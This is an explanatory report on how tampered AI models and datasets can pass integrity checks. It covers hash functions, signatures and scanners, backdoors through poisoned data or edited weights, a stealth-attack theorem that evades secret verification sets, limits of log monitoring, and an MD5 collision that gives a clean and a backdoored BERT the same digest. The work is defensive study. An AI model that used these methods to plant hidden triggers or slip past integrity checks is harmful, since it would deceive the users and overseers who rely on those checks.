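# Stealthy tampering with shared AI models and datasets that passes integrity checks

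## What do integrity checks on shared models and datasets verify?

Most people who use an AI model download one that someone else trained, often from a hub, a public site where people publish models and datasets. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating such downloads, lists Hugging Face, Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo among the popular hubs. An artifact is any file or set of files shared this way, such as a model's numerical weights, a dataset, a tokenizer or a configuration file. An integrity check is any test meant to show that an artifact is the one its publisher released. The usual check computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the received file's contents, and compares it with a reference digest that the publisher or the hub has posted. Users may also verify a digital signature or run a scanner that looks for dangerous code. Stealthy tampering is a harmful change to an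 artifact that a stated set of checks does not reveal.

A harmful model or dataset can pass an integrity check for four reasons. The hash function, which produces the digests, may be broken, letting an attacker make two different files with the same digest. Someone may have tampered with the file before it was hashed. The check may cover only part of what runs on the user's machine. Finally, the model or data may change after the check. Each problem needs its own remedy, and a stronger hash function helps only with the first.

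### What a download contains

A downloaded model is rarely one file. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide lists 26 files in the repository of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Eleven of them, totaling 5.6 gigabytes, hold versions of the model's weights in seven file formats for different software. Most users need only one version. Three versions in one of the formats differ in numerical precision; the largest takes up 496 megabytes and the 8-bit version 125. Storing weights at lower precision to save memory and computation is called quantization.

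The other fifteen files are small. Some hold settings, such as the shape of the network, and some belong to the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. Publishers typically version and distribute the weights and tokenizer together because their vocabularies have to match (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Some repositories also include their own program code. So a user who has compared the digest of the main weights file has checked one of 26 files, and the software will read several of the others.

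A dataset consists mostly of records, such as texts, images or table rows, often stored in a compact binary format (Hugging Face's *Xet* documentation gives Parquet as an example). If people or software have annotated the records, the dataset also includes their labels. Cesarano and Monperrus also list the training, validation and test splits, and metadata on how the makers filtered and cleaned the raw material. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends that model developers keep a fuller manifest, with the exact version and origin of every source, checksums, usage statistics and each transformation of the raw data. A dataset on a hub may come with much less.

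### One download, from publisher to user

Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system for source code that handles very large files poorly. When a publisher uploads a large weights file, the hub therefore stores it separately and leaves a small pointer file in the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer records the file's size and its digest under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. The hub stores this digest, which dates from the upload, in the same repository that lists the file. Small files, such as settings, stay in Git, which identifies them using the older hash function SHA-1. Git also gives each revision of the whole repository an identifier, the commit hash.

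When a user asks for a model, the client software turns a name such as "main" into a commit hash, fetches the files of that revision and saves them in a local cache. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* documentation explains that each cached file is named after its digest, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256 and 40 for SHA-1. The file name doesn't prove that the client verified the file, because the hub sends the digest along with it and a client can use that digest as the name without recomputing it from the bytes received. In an older release of the client, shown in a copy of Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the plain download function compared the file's size with the expected size but did not compute a digest at that step. The current client may behave differently. Hugging Face's newer storage system, Xet, splits files into chunks, and IETF's *XET* (2025),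 a draft specification of its protocol, gives every chunk and file a cryptographic hash of its content, which makes verification possible.

A separate command, "hf cache verify", compares local files with the checksums on the hub. It lists any mismatches and exits with an error if it finds one. It only warns about missing or extra files, unless the user asks for an error there too. If the files match, the local copy is identical to the hub's copy of that revision.

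However, the file and the reference digest come from the same place. An intruder who takes over the publisher's account can upload altered weights as a new revision. The hub will record the altered file's digest, so the command will report a match. To catch this, the user needs a reference digest from somewhere the intruder does not control, such as the publisher's own site or a record of an earlier download that the user trusts.

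### What a hash function guarantees

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a digest of fixed length, say n bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives, in practice, an unrelated one. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out three properties that an approved function should have:

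- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

For downloads, the last two matter most. An attacker who wants to swap an already published model for a doctored one needs a second preimage, because the published file and its digest are already fixed. If the attacker can prepare a clean file and a harmful one before publication, they need only a collision, which takes far less computation to find.

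A collision takes fewer trials to find than a preimage or second preimage because any two trial files can match, whereas the other two searches must match a fixed target. Suppose the function behaves as if it drew each digest at random from the 2^n possible values. Each trial file then matches a fixed target with probability 1/2^n, so finding a preimage or second preimage takes about 2^n trials on average. In a collision search, k files form k(k−1)/2 pairs, or roughly k²/2, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of matches is therefore about k²/2^(n+1). At k = 2^(n/2), this is one half, and the probability of at least one match is about 39%. The same counting explains why a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

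| Digest length | Preimage or second preimage | Time at a trillion trials per second | Collision | Time at a trillion trials per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 trials | about 10^19 years | 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 trials | about 7 months |
| 256 bits | 2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 trials | about 4 × 10^57 years | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 trials | about 10^19 years |

Even a flawless 128-bit hash function would give weak protection against collisions. MD5, the best-known function of that length, is weaker still, because researchers can produce MD5 collisions with a tiny fraction of the computation that brute force requires.

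For SHA-256, NIST gives the strengths in the bottom row, 256 bits against preimages and 128 against collisions. The strength against second preimages is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. GPT-2's 548-megabyte weights file has about 8.6 million blocks, which reduces the strength by 23 bits to 233, still far beyond what any computer can break. SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest and would offer 80 bits against collisions if brute force were the best attack, but NIST puts its strength below 80. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

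When a SHA-256 digest matches its reference, a user can be sure that the received file is bit-for-bit identical to the one used to compute the reference. The match doesn't establish who computed the reference or whether the file was already compromised at the time.

### Signatures, scanners and behavioural tests

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for exactly the bytes in a file. The publisher computes the file's digest and signs it with a private key. The user recomputes the digest from the received file and verifies the signature against the publisher's public key or identity. *Sentry* describes this procedure for Sigstore, a signing system that ties signatures to login identities and logs them. An intruder who alters a file on the hub can post a new digest beside it, but cannot sign as the publisher without the publisher's key or login. The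 signature does not show whether the publisher was right to vouch for the file. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that produces signed records of training runs, runs a similar check on individual files. It hashes the artifact and compares the result with the hash in the record, which confirms that the artifact is the one recorded.

Scanners search model files for code or patterns that their makers know to be dangerous. Some file formats for weights allow a file to run code on the user's machine while it is being loaded, and Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face that did this. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one research system, MALHUG, which extracts scripts from a repository, analyses deserialization (the step that turns a stored file back into objects in memory) and applies semantic checks. The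 paper also mentions a complementary remedy, file formats that leave less room for code to run at loading. A scanner needs no reference digest, so it can flag a file that was already malicious when its publisher released it. But harmful behaviour can also be encoded in the numerical values of the weights, where there is no code for a scanner to find.

A behavioural test runs the model and examines the output. Cesarano and Monperrus name two frameworks for this, HELM and lm-eval-harness, which a team can use before release to test a model with benchmark questions, adversarial prompts and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team decides which tests to run and what score is good enough. Anyone who downloads the model can do the same. This is the only check described here that looks directly at what the model does, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

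### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

A backdoor exploits that weakness. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on a public collection of emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". An attacker has added several hundred spam messages that contain an odd phrase, "violet harbour", and labelled them all "not spam". The filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail. Altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants is called poisoning. The hidden behaviour, which appears only under a particular condition, is a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is the trigger.

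On ordinary mail the filter can work as well as a clean one. If one email in a million happens to contain "violet harbour", a test set of 10,000 emails has about a 1% chance of including the phrase even once, and a single misfiled message would look like an ordinary mistake. (Not all poisoning aims at a backdoor. An attacker may simply want the model to be worse, or biased, across the board, and a good test set has a better chance of showing that.)

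Poisoned training data is one of several routes. The Coalition for Secure AI also describes attackers who train an existing model further on poisoned data, and attackers who alter weights directly during transfer or storage. Its guidance discusses these together as threats to models passing between organisations, but a digest can reveal only changes made after the publisher computed it. The user's comparison therefore fails if someone later alters the weights in transit. It succeeds if the model was poisoned before publication, because the publisher and the user hash the same backdoored file.

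### Why a matching digest leaves the making of a model unknown

For ordinary software, a hash can give evidence about how a file was made if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and build environment always yield the same program, bit for bit. An outsider can independently rebuild the program, hash the result and compare the digest with that of the released version. If the digests differ, something other than the published source went into the release.

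Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this fails for models, based on a distinction between symbolic and trained artifacts. A symbolic artifact, such as a training script, a prompt template or a container image (a packaged software environment), specifies behaviour through explicit logic. People can work out what it does by reading it, or regenerate it from source. A trained artifact holds its behaviour in parameters shaped by the training data and a partly random process. Model weights are the main case, but adapters, merged models and quantized versions also count. They say that inspection alone does not reveal how a trained artifact will behave.

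An outsider who repeats the training also can't expect to get the same file. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors add huge numbers of values in parallel, in an order that can depend on scheduling, and the small discrepancies compound over millions of training steps. Cesarano and Monperrus add that the software framework's choice of internal operations, the drivers and the operating-system version can also change the numbers. Two untampered runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore produce different weights, and so different digests. A mismatch between a published model and a retrained one is expected and is not evidence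 of tampering.

This is somewhat overstated, because a small training run on fixed hardware with deterministic settings can repeat exactly. But it does describe large-scale training as developers normally carry it out, and the typical person who downloads a large model has neither the data nor the machines to repeat its training. Datasets also don't fit neatly into either kind of artifact, because each record is readable but there can be too many for anyone to read them all. LAION-5B, an image dataset, has five billion records, and image generators had already been trained on it when the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it.

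Despite these qualifications, the hash of a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) "authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it", as Cesarano and Monperrus write. The company may have trained its spam filter on clean or poisoned emails. Either way, it computes the digest from the finished file, posts it and perhaps signs it. The user checks the received file against that digest without using the training data. The check therefore succeeds in both cases, and correctly, because the user does have the company's file.

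Digests can help verify how a model was produced, as well as identify the final download. Cesarano and Monperrus propose dividing production into steps and comparing hashes wherever a step is deterministic, as data preprocessing, format conversion and quantization can be. Someone who has the original weights and knows the exact procedure could then quantize them again and compare the result with the published quantized file. Training could not be checked this way, so a user would need evidence that the developer followed a stated procedure under controlled conditions.

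## What makes tampering stealthy, and how is stealth classified and measured?

A harmful change to a model is stealthy only against a particular check. If an intruder adds a backdoor to the spam filter's weights after the company has posted the digest, a test on ordinary emails won't reveal the change, but a digest comparison will. If the company trained the filter on poisoned emails, neither check is likely to reveal anything. So the claim that an attack is "undetectable" means little unless its author names the check and says what the checker can compare the model with, whether a digest, a published accuracy figure or the outputs of a clean copy.

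### Same file or same behaviour

Researchers have used two criteria for stealth. The stricter one requires the tampered file to have the same digest and size as the clean one, and the tampered model to have the same clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack must still work when the trigger appears. The size condition matters because two files of different lengths can share a digest, and some download software compares only sizes. Nobody can feasibly meet the digest condition with SHA-256, but it is feasible with MD5, and the next section describes an experiment with MD5.

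The strict criterion assumes that a clean file exists. If someone poisoned the model before anyone hashed it, there may be no clean version to match, in which case the criterion doesn't apply but the user is no safer.

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, propose a criterion based on the system's behaviour rather than its bytes. The owner of an AI system keeps a secret verification set, a list of inputs with the outputs that the uncompromised system gave for them. The owner can rerun the inputs at any time and check whether the outputs have changed. The attacker can edit the system but cannot see the list.

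To state this in symbols, they split the system into two parts. A function Φ turns an input u into a list of n numbers, its latent representation, much as the earlier layers of a neural network do. A function F turns those numbers into a score. The attacker replaces F with a modified version Fₐ. Given a small tolerance ε ≥ 0 and a target change Δ > 0, the attack succeeds if, for the verification set V and some trigger input u′ that only the attacker knows:

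- |F(Φ(u)) − Fₐ(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every u in V
- |F(Φ(u′)) − Fₐ(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ

Say the spam filter gives each email a score between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.001 and Δ = 0.9. The modified filter must score every email on the owner's list within 0.001 of the original score. On the attacker's own email, it might return 0.04 where the original returned 0.97, a change of 0.93.

The behavioural criterion requires agreement with the original model, whether or not the original's answers are right, which is more demanding than equal accuracy. Two filters that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of emails if they make their mistakes on different ones. The behavioural criterion therefore restricts what the model does on the tested inputs more than the strict criterion does, but it restricts the file less, allowing any number of bytes to differ.

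An attack can satisfy one criterion and fail the other. An owner who recorded the clean system's outputs could also have recorded its digest, and would then detect the modified file immediately. Tyukin and colleagues recommend that the owner compute a fast hash of the network while the system is in use. A downloader usually has no outputs from a known clean copy, and can only compare the model's accuracy with the figure the publisher reports.

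### What the feasibility result assumes

Tyukin and colleagues prove that an attacker can meet the behavioural criterion with high probability without seeing the verification set. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The attacker can change the system's code or parameters. They do not need to retrain it.
- The verification set is finite. The attacker knows an upper limit M on its size but none of its contents.
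- The attacker knows a distance R such that the latent representation of every verification input lies within R of the origin. In the experiments, they estimated R from about 1% of the available images.
- The latent space is "input reachable", which means that for any point on a certain sphere in that space, some actual input has a representation close to it. The attacker must also be able to find that input.

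The theorem guarantees a probability of success of at least 1 − M·p, where p limits the chance that the planted change reacts to any single verification input. If the attacker can hit the chosen point exactly,

p = [1 / (2√π)] · [Γ(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1/2)] · (1/φ) · (1 − φ²)^((n−1)/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the attacker's settings. The last factor matters most. It raises a number below 1 to a power of about n/2, so p shrinks exponentially as n grows. The reason is geometric. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a direction drawn at random is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction fixed beforehand. A change tuned to one random direction will therefore probably stay silent on every input in a list that the owner drew up without knowing that direction.

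With n = 200 and φ = 0.3, p is about 8 in a million. For a verification set of 2,500 inputs, M·p is about 0.02, so the attack succeeds with probability at least 98%. This guarantee depends heavily on how precisely the attacker hits the chosen point. For the same settings, Tyukin and colleagues calculate that it falls to 95.6% with a relative error of 1%, and to 10.5% with an error of 5%. At 10%, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing, although the attack might still work.

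Keeping the verification set secret prevents the attacker from testing the change against it, but the theorem shows that the attacker may not need to. A larger set helps in some cases. At φ = 0.3, about 126,000 inputs would be enough to void the theorem's guarantee. But if the attacker can reach φ = 0.8, p becomes so small that no set of practical size would make a difference. The owner is better protected by the digest, or by a model that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Tyukin and colleagues suggest narrower layers and pruning (removing redundant neurons), since both leave less room for a hidden change.

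Their experiments fit the theory only loosely. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked it 20 times. In 13 attacks, the planted neuron stayed inactive on all 1,000 verification images. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 43% and 82%. On average only about 9 of the network's 128 latent numbers were non-zero, so the effective dimension was far lower than 128, which should hinder the attacker according to the theory. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all 20 attacks succeeded when they added a neuron and 17 of 20 when they overwrote an existing one. Restricting the attack to fewer dimensions cut these counts to 10 and 8, until they changed another setting. They also treated pixel values as real numbers, whereas image files normally store whole numbers, and did not test how rounding would affect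 the result. The networks were small by present standards, so the experiments show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it would work on a large language model.

### Four ways past a digest

A matching digest shows that the model now running is harmless only if four assumptions hold. Equal digests must mean equal files, which is not guaranteed if the hash function is broken. The file must have been clean when someone computed the reference digest, so the check misses any earlier tampering. The digest must cover everything the software will read, so the check also misses tampering in any part left out. Finally, the software must run the artifact as the user checked it, which fails if the artifact changes after the check.

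This classification is specific to this report. It groups attacks by which assumption fails, because the remedy depends on that.

Tampering is early if it happens before someone computes the reference digest, whether or not the file has already been published. Whether an attack is early can therefore depend on which digest a user checks against. If an intruder uploads altered weights through a hijacked account, the tampering is early for a user who relies on the hub's new digest, but not for one who kept last month's.

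Some attacks belong in two categories. Researchers have built backdoors that stay dormant in full-precision weights and become active when the user quantizes the weights. The attacker prepares the weights before they are hashed, but the harmful behaviour appears only after the integrity check. A digest of the quantized file would help only if it came from someone who had tested that version.

### How published classifications divide the field

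*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) classifies backdoors by where an attacker inserts them and where a defender could find them. Its diagram traces a model from raw data through training and compilation (translation into machine code) to the running system. Letters mark where an attacker could act, and numbers mark where a defender could look. A 2024 poster by Clifford and colleagues has 24 of each. Ordinary data poisoning enters at A, the raw data. An attacker who changes only the order of the training examples acts at F, and one who edits the finished weights acts at P. The attack introduced in *ImpNet* enters at I, inside the compiler.

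Clifford and colleagues then grade each attack's backdoor at each observation point as absent, detectable, detectable in theory but difficult to find in practice, present but undetectable, or present and detectable only at a later stage. These grades help in judging a proposed defence. For example, inspecting the training data cannot reveal a backdoor that a compiler adds afterwards. Even a defender who holds the weights may be unable to find a backdoor in them, since cryptographers have built some for which detection is computationally infeasible. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a defender can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserts them.

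Security companies tend to start from the component under attack. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, count 22 supply-chain threats in four groups:

- Artifact and format vulnerabilities (seven types) include code that runs when software loads a file, tampered tokenizers or templates, hidden libraries and altered metadata.
- Model manipulation and tampering (five) covers poisoned training data, changed labels, altered weights, malicious adapters or merged models, and manipulated snapshots or shards (the pieces into which publishers split large weight files).
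- Dependency and distribution compromise (five) includes malicious packages, compromised registries or mirrors, lookalike names, forced downgrades to older versions and swapped artifacts in build systems.
- Operational and runtime threats (five) includes code execution on loading, unauthorized access to the system or network, extraction of the model and tampering with logs. The framework's text lists six items for this group, which would make 23 in all.

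The Cisco list is useful to a team deciding what to monitor, but its groups overlap. Code hidden in a model file belongs to the first group, while the execution of that code when the file is loaded belongs to the last. The list also includes threats that involve no tampering, such as extracting a model's weights.

The three schemes line up approximately as follows.

| Way past the digest | Stages in the scheme of Clifford and colleagues | Threats in the Cisco framework | Remedy |
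|---|---|---|---|
| Broken hash function | No separate stage | None listed | A stronger hash function |
| Tampering before hashing | Data, sampling, training, weights | Poisoned data, changed labels, altered weights, malicious adapters | Evidence of how the model was made, and tests of its behaviour |
| Partial coverage | Model architecture, if it is in an unchecked file | Tampered tokenizers, hidden libraries, altered metadata | A digest for every file the software reads |
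| Change after the check | Compiler, runtime software, operating system | Artifacts swapped during a build, dependencies replaced | Checks on later versions and on the tools that produce them |

Neither published scheme has a category for a broken hash function. In Clifford and colleagues' scheme, a tampered weights file would enter at P whether or not its digest collides with the original's, although the user's check catches the file only if the digests differ. However, the category "tampering before hashing" combines poisoned data and edited weights, which require different investigations. A defender needs the four-way classification to understand why a digest matched, but will get more from the published schemes' letters and numbers when deciding where to look next.

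### Measures used in experiments

A digest match is the simplest result to report because the digests are either equal or not. A useful report must name the hash function, the files hashed and the source of the reference digest. Without these details, "the hash matched" could refer to SHA-256 digests of all 26 files in GPT-2's repository or to an MD5 digest of one.

Clean accuracy indicates whether ordinary testing would arouse suspicion. Clifford and colleagues prefer to report the benign accuracy decrease, the fall in clean accuracy that comes with the backdoor, because it depends less on how good the clean model was. For BadNets, an early attack through poisoned training data, they list an average decrease of 2.4%, but individual results range from a gain of 2.5% to a loss of 13.6%, which an owner would probably notice. Sampling noise can hide small decreases. If a model is 90% accurate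 and the test set has 10,000 inputs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a user who compares their own result with a published figure could not detect a true loss of 0.2 points.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It should be compared with how often a clean model gives the same output. If the attacker wants images labelled "7" and a clean model already gives that label to a tenth of the test images, a success rate of 10% is no evidence that the attack worked. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Clifford and colleagues list 89.1% for a backdoor in a model's architecture, but that figure counts any wrong answer, because this type of backdoor cannot make the model give a particular one. An attack that reorders training data averages 45.1%, with results from 16.2% to 91.0%.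 Clifford and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, since the original experiments used different models, datasets and triggers.

High accuracy and a high success rate don't show how likely a tester is to find the trigger by chance. Clifford and colleagues measure this in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the trigger for someone who already knows its general form. Their text trigger has about 22 bits, or roughly four million possibilities, and a search of Wikipedia found no instance of it, so using a larger random test set does little to improve the chance of finding it.

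Scanners and other detectors should be judged by both their detection rate, the share of malicious artifacts they flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of harmless artifacts they flag. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so lowering the threshold can increase the detection rate, which reaches 100% if the detector flags everything. Papers on new attacks often give neither rate. Clifford and colleagues, for instance, argue that each known family of defences would miss their backdoor or catch it only with considerable drawbacks. This is informative, but a hub can't use such an argument to determine how many files a scanner would catch.

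Many users fine-tune a downloaded model (train it further on their own data), which may weaken or erase a backdoor. To test whether a backdoor survives, researchers measure the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning, along with clean accuracy. They should also report how much data and training they used, because a backdoor that survives fine-tuning on a hundred examples may not survive a million. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so it is a poor remedy for a backdoor elsewhere, such as in the architecture or compiled code.

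Finally, an experiment should state what access the attacker had and what the attack cost. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) describe attackers by what they know, what they can alter and what they want. They also include cost, since a rational attacker will not spend more than the attack is worth. Their survey of 271 people who work with AI found that research papers often assume the attacker has too much access. Studies of poisoning and backdoors, in particular, tend to assume control over a larger fraction of the training data than outsiders could get in practice.

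Respondents were recruited through social media, personal contacts and online communities, so they may not be typical of the industry. More importantly, the survey's questions covered outsiders' access to a company's data and models. The survey is good evidence that outsiders often lack the access that papers assume, but it doesn't address the risk of downloading a model from an unknown publisher, who may be the attacker and control all of the training data and the weights.

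### How much monitoring reveals

A defender can also monitor the computer that runs the artifact. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, tested how much of an attack such monitoring reveals. They staged seven attacks on Windows and Linux machines in a controlled environment, while simulated users browsed, installed updates and copied files. Four attacks used malicious Python or JavaScript packages, one used a doctored installer and one used stolen credentials from a software build system. In the seventh, a company deployed a backdoored model that, when triggered, contacted the attacker and then sent data out.

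The researchers found direct traces of an attack in 2,919 of the logs' roughly 590,000 records. They then used software to reconstruct each attack from the logs. It applied fixed rules to recognise up to five broad steps: installation, authentication, download, outbound connection and removal of data. The software recovered a modest proportion of the expected steps.

| Logs used | Attacks covered | Expected steps recovered |
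|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 6 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Best pair of sources | 3 | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| All available sources | 7 | 13 of 27 (48%) |

On the three attacks for which Tan and colleagues tested pairs of sources, the best single source recovered 5 of 11 steps and the best pair recovered 7, an improvement by a factor of 1.4. They report a factor of about 1.6, but the two figures behind that ratio cover different sets of attacks. Using every available source on the same three attacks also recovered 7 steps, which supports their broader point that the choice of sources matters more than the number.

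In the backdoored-model attack, 635 of 222,046 records contained a trace of the attack. The software recovered two of the three expected steps, the outbound connection and the removal of data, but missed the download. A single network monitor was enough to find both. According to an appendix, adding all the other logs produced only two more steps, neither of them part of the expected attack, so half of the reported steps were wrong. This contradicts the main results table, which gives an average precision (the share of reported steps that are correct) of 1.000 for all seven attacks with full logs.

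When the researchers went back to the raw logs, they found at least partial evidence for all 14 missing steps. Their rules had overlooked ten, and the evidence for the other four was ambiguous. The recovery rates therefore reflect how cautious the rules were as much as the limits of the logs.

For tampered models, the bigger limitation is the choice of backdoor. This one opened a network connection, which a network monitor can record. The spam filter that lets "violet harbour" through runs the same way as always, and only its answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that system logs can show normal operation in such cases. Monitoring may catch a backdoor that triggers further activity on the computer, but it does not replace testing the model's behaviour.

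### Why most alarms can be false

Tan and colleagues also counted how many stretches of log activity a defender would have to examine. Searching only for the first step of an attack flagged 74 harmless stretches and 71 from attacks. Requiring signs of later steps reduced these to 21 and 36, while still including all seven attacks. More than half of the remaining stretches came from attacks, but only because the researchers had staged an attack in every scenario. Malicious files are presumably a tiny minority on a public hub, so a smaller share of alarms there would probably be real.

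Suppose a hub holds 1,000,000 files, of which 400 are malicious. Its scanner has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 380 of the malicious files and misses 20. It also flags 9,996 of the 999,600 harmless files. The hub's staff therefore receive 10,376 alarms, of which only 380, about 3.7%, are real.

In general, if a fraction b of files is malicious, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

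b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When b is very small, lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than raising detection by a few points. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add 20 real alarms and still leave fewer than 4% of alarms real. Cutting false positives from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly four in five alarms would be real. Half the alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. Running a second scanner, also with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate, on only the flagged files would help almost as much as the cut to 0.01% if the two scanners' errors were independent. Scanners that look for similar patterns tend to make the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

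Passing the scan lowers the chance that a randomly chosen file is malicious from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 49,500. This assumes the scanner still catches 95% of malicious files, which it may not do if attackers can test their files against it before uploading them.

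## Can a tampered file have the same hash as a clean one?

A tampered file can have the same hash as a clean one if the check uses MD5 or SHA-1 and the attacker prepares both files. Nobody has published a way to do this with SHA-256. Deng, Zhang and Shao (2023), in *Seeing Is Not Always Believing*, demonstrated the attack with MD5 on a language model and an image dataset. Their harmful files have the same hashes as clean files they also made, but not as the original files other people had already published, which greatly limits what the attack can do.

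### Identical and chosen prefixes

Write P‖S for a file that begins with the data P and continues with the data S. In an identical-prefix collision, two files have the same beginning and different continuations:

MD5(P‖S) = MD5(P‖S′)

In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker also picks two different beginnings:

MD5(P‖S) = MD5(P′‖S′)

The attacker has to compute S and S′, which look like random bytes, so an identical-prefix collision normally gives two files that differ only in a short stretch of gibberish. Deng and colleagues consider this the less dangerous kind of collision. Some file formats make it more useful to an attacker. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017) used a prefix designed so that two colliding PDF files could display different documents. The format matters less with a chosen-prefix collision, because P can be a complete clean model and P′ a complete backdoored one.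 Leurent and Peyrin note in *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions* (2019) that such collisions are usually much harder to produce but have a much larger practical impact.

The gibberish can come before the end of the file. MD5 reads a file in blocks of 512 bits and updates a 128-bit internal state after each one. If two files of equal length reach the same state at the same point and have identical contents from there on, their digests match. A defender who inspects only the last few bytes could therefore miss the gibberish.

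### How far researchers have broken each function

Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, in *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack*, date the first MD5 collision to 2004. An ordinary MD5 collision now takes about 2^24.1 (18 million) evaluations of the function's internal step, according to a figure cited in *A Formula That Generates Hash Collisions* (2018). That is about a trillion times fewer than brute force needs, and a laptop can do it in seconds. Chosen-prefix collisions took about a day until 2024, according to *Vulnerability demonstrated in RADIUS/UDP network protocol*, an announcement from the Dutch research institute CWI. That year, researchers attacking RADIUS, a protocol for logging in to networks, cut the time to less than five minutes.

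SHA-1 collisions are more expensive. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 by running 900 graphics processors for two months, which cost $75,000. They estimated that the same computation could be done for $45,000 on cheap rented processors. The attack took about 2^63.4 operations, compared with 2^80 for a brute-force collision.

They used the collision to create two keys for PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages. The keys had different identities, but their certificates had the same SHA-1 digest, so anyone who certified the first key also unknowingly certified the second. A signed model has the same weakness if the publisher signs an MD5 or SHA-1 digest, because the signature is also valid for any other file with that digest.

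Despite more than twenty years of intense scrutiny, the best collision attacks on SHA-256 still work only on simplified versions of it (Nejati and Bright, 2024). The full function processes each block in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps.

In 2013, the record for a collision that researchers could compute in practice was 28 steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (2024) raised it to 31 with a computation that took 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 35 in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*.

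Beyond that, the computation required rises steeply. In a second paper, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026), Li, Liu and others estimate that a 36-step collision would take 2^58.1 operations, or under four days at a trillion operations per second. A 38-step collision would take 2^104.3 operations, about 80 trillion times as many, or about 800 billion years at the same speed. Their method gives no effective attack on SHA-256 at 39 steps, and the full function has 64. A new technique could change this, but recent progress is no reason to expect a collision for the full function soon.

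### A clean and a backdoored BERT with one digest

Deng and colleagues trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used an existing method, RIPPLe, to put a backdoor in a second copy. They slightly altered both copies and added collision data, so that the two files shared an MD5 digest and were exactly the same size as the original.

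For the dataset, they poisoned CIFAR-10 with an existing method that makes a model trained on the data misclassify a chosen image. They trained an image classifier from scratch on each version.

| File | MD5 digest | Size in bytes | Clean accuracy | Prediction on trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean | 6613…c79d | 438,006,125 | 0.923 | 0.051 |
| BERT, backdoored | a250…3fdf | 438,006,125 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
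| BERT, clean, colliding | 950f…e4db | 438,006,125 | 0.923 | 0.051 |
| BERT, backdoored, colliding | 950f…e4db | 438,006,125 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | c58f…349a | 170,498,071 | 0.917 | "autopilot" |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | 79f8…cf4e | 169,587,629 | 0.917 | "cat" |
| CIFAR-10, clean, colliding | bb49…bf70 | 170,498,071 | 0.917 | "autopilot" |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned, colliding | bb49…bf70 | 170,498,071 | 0.917 | "cat" |

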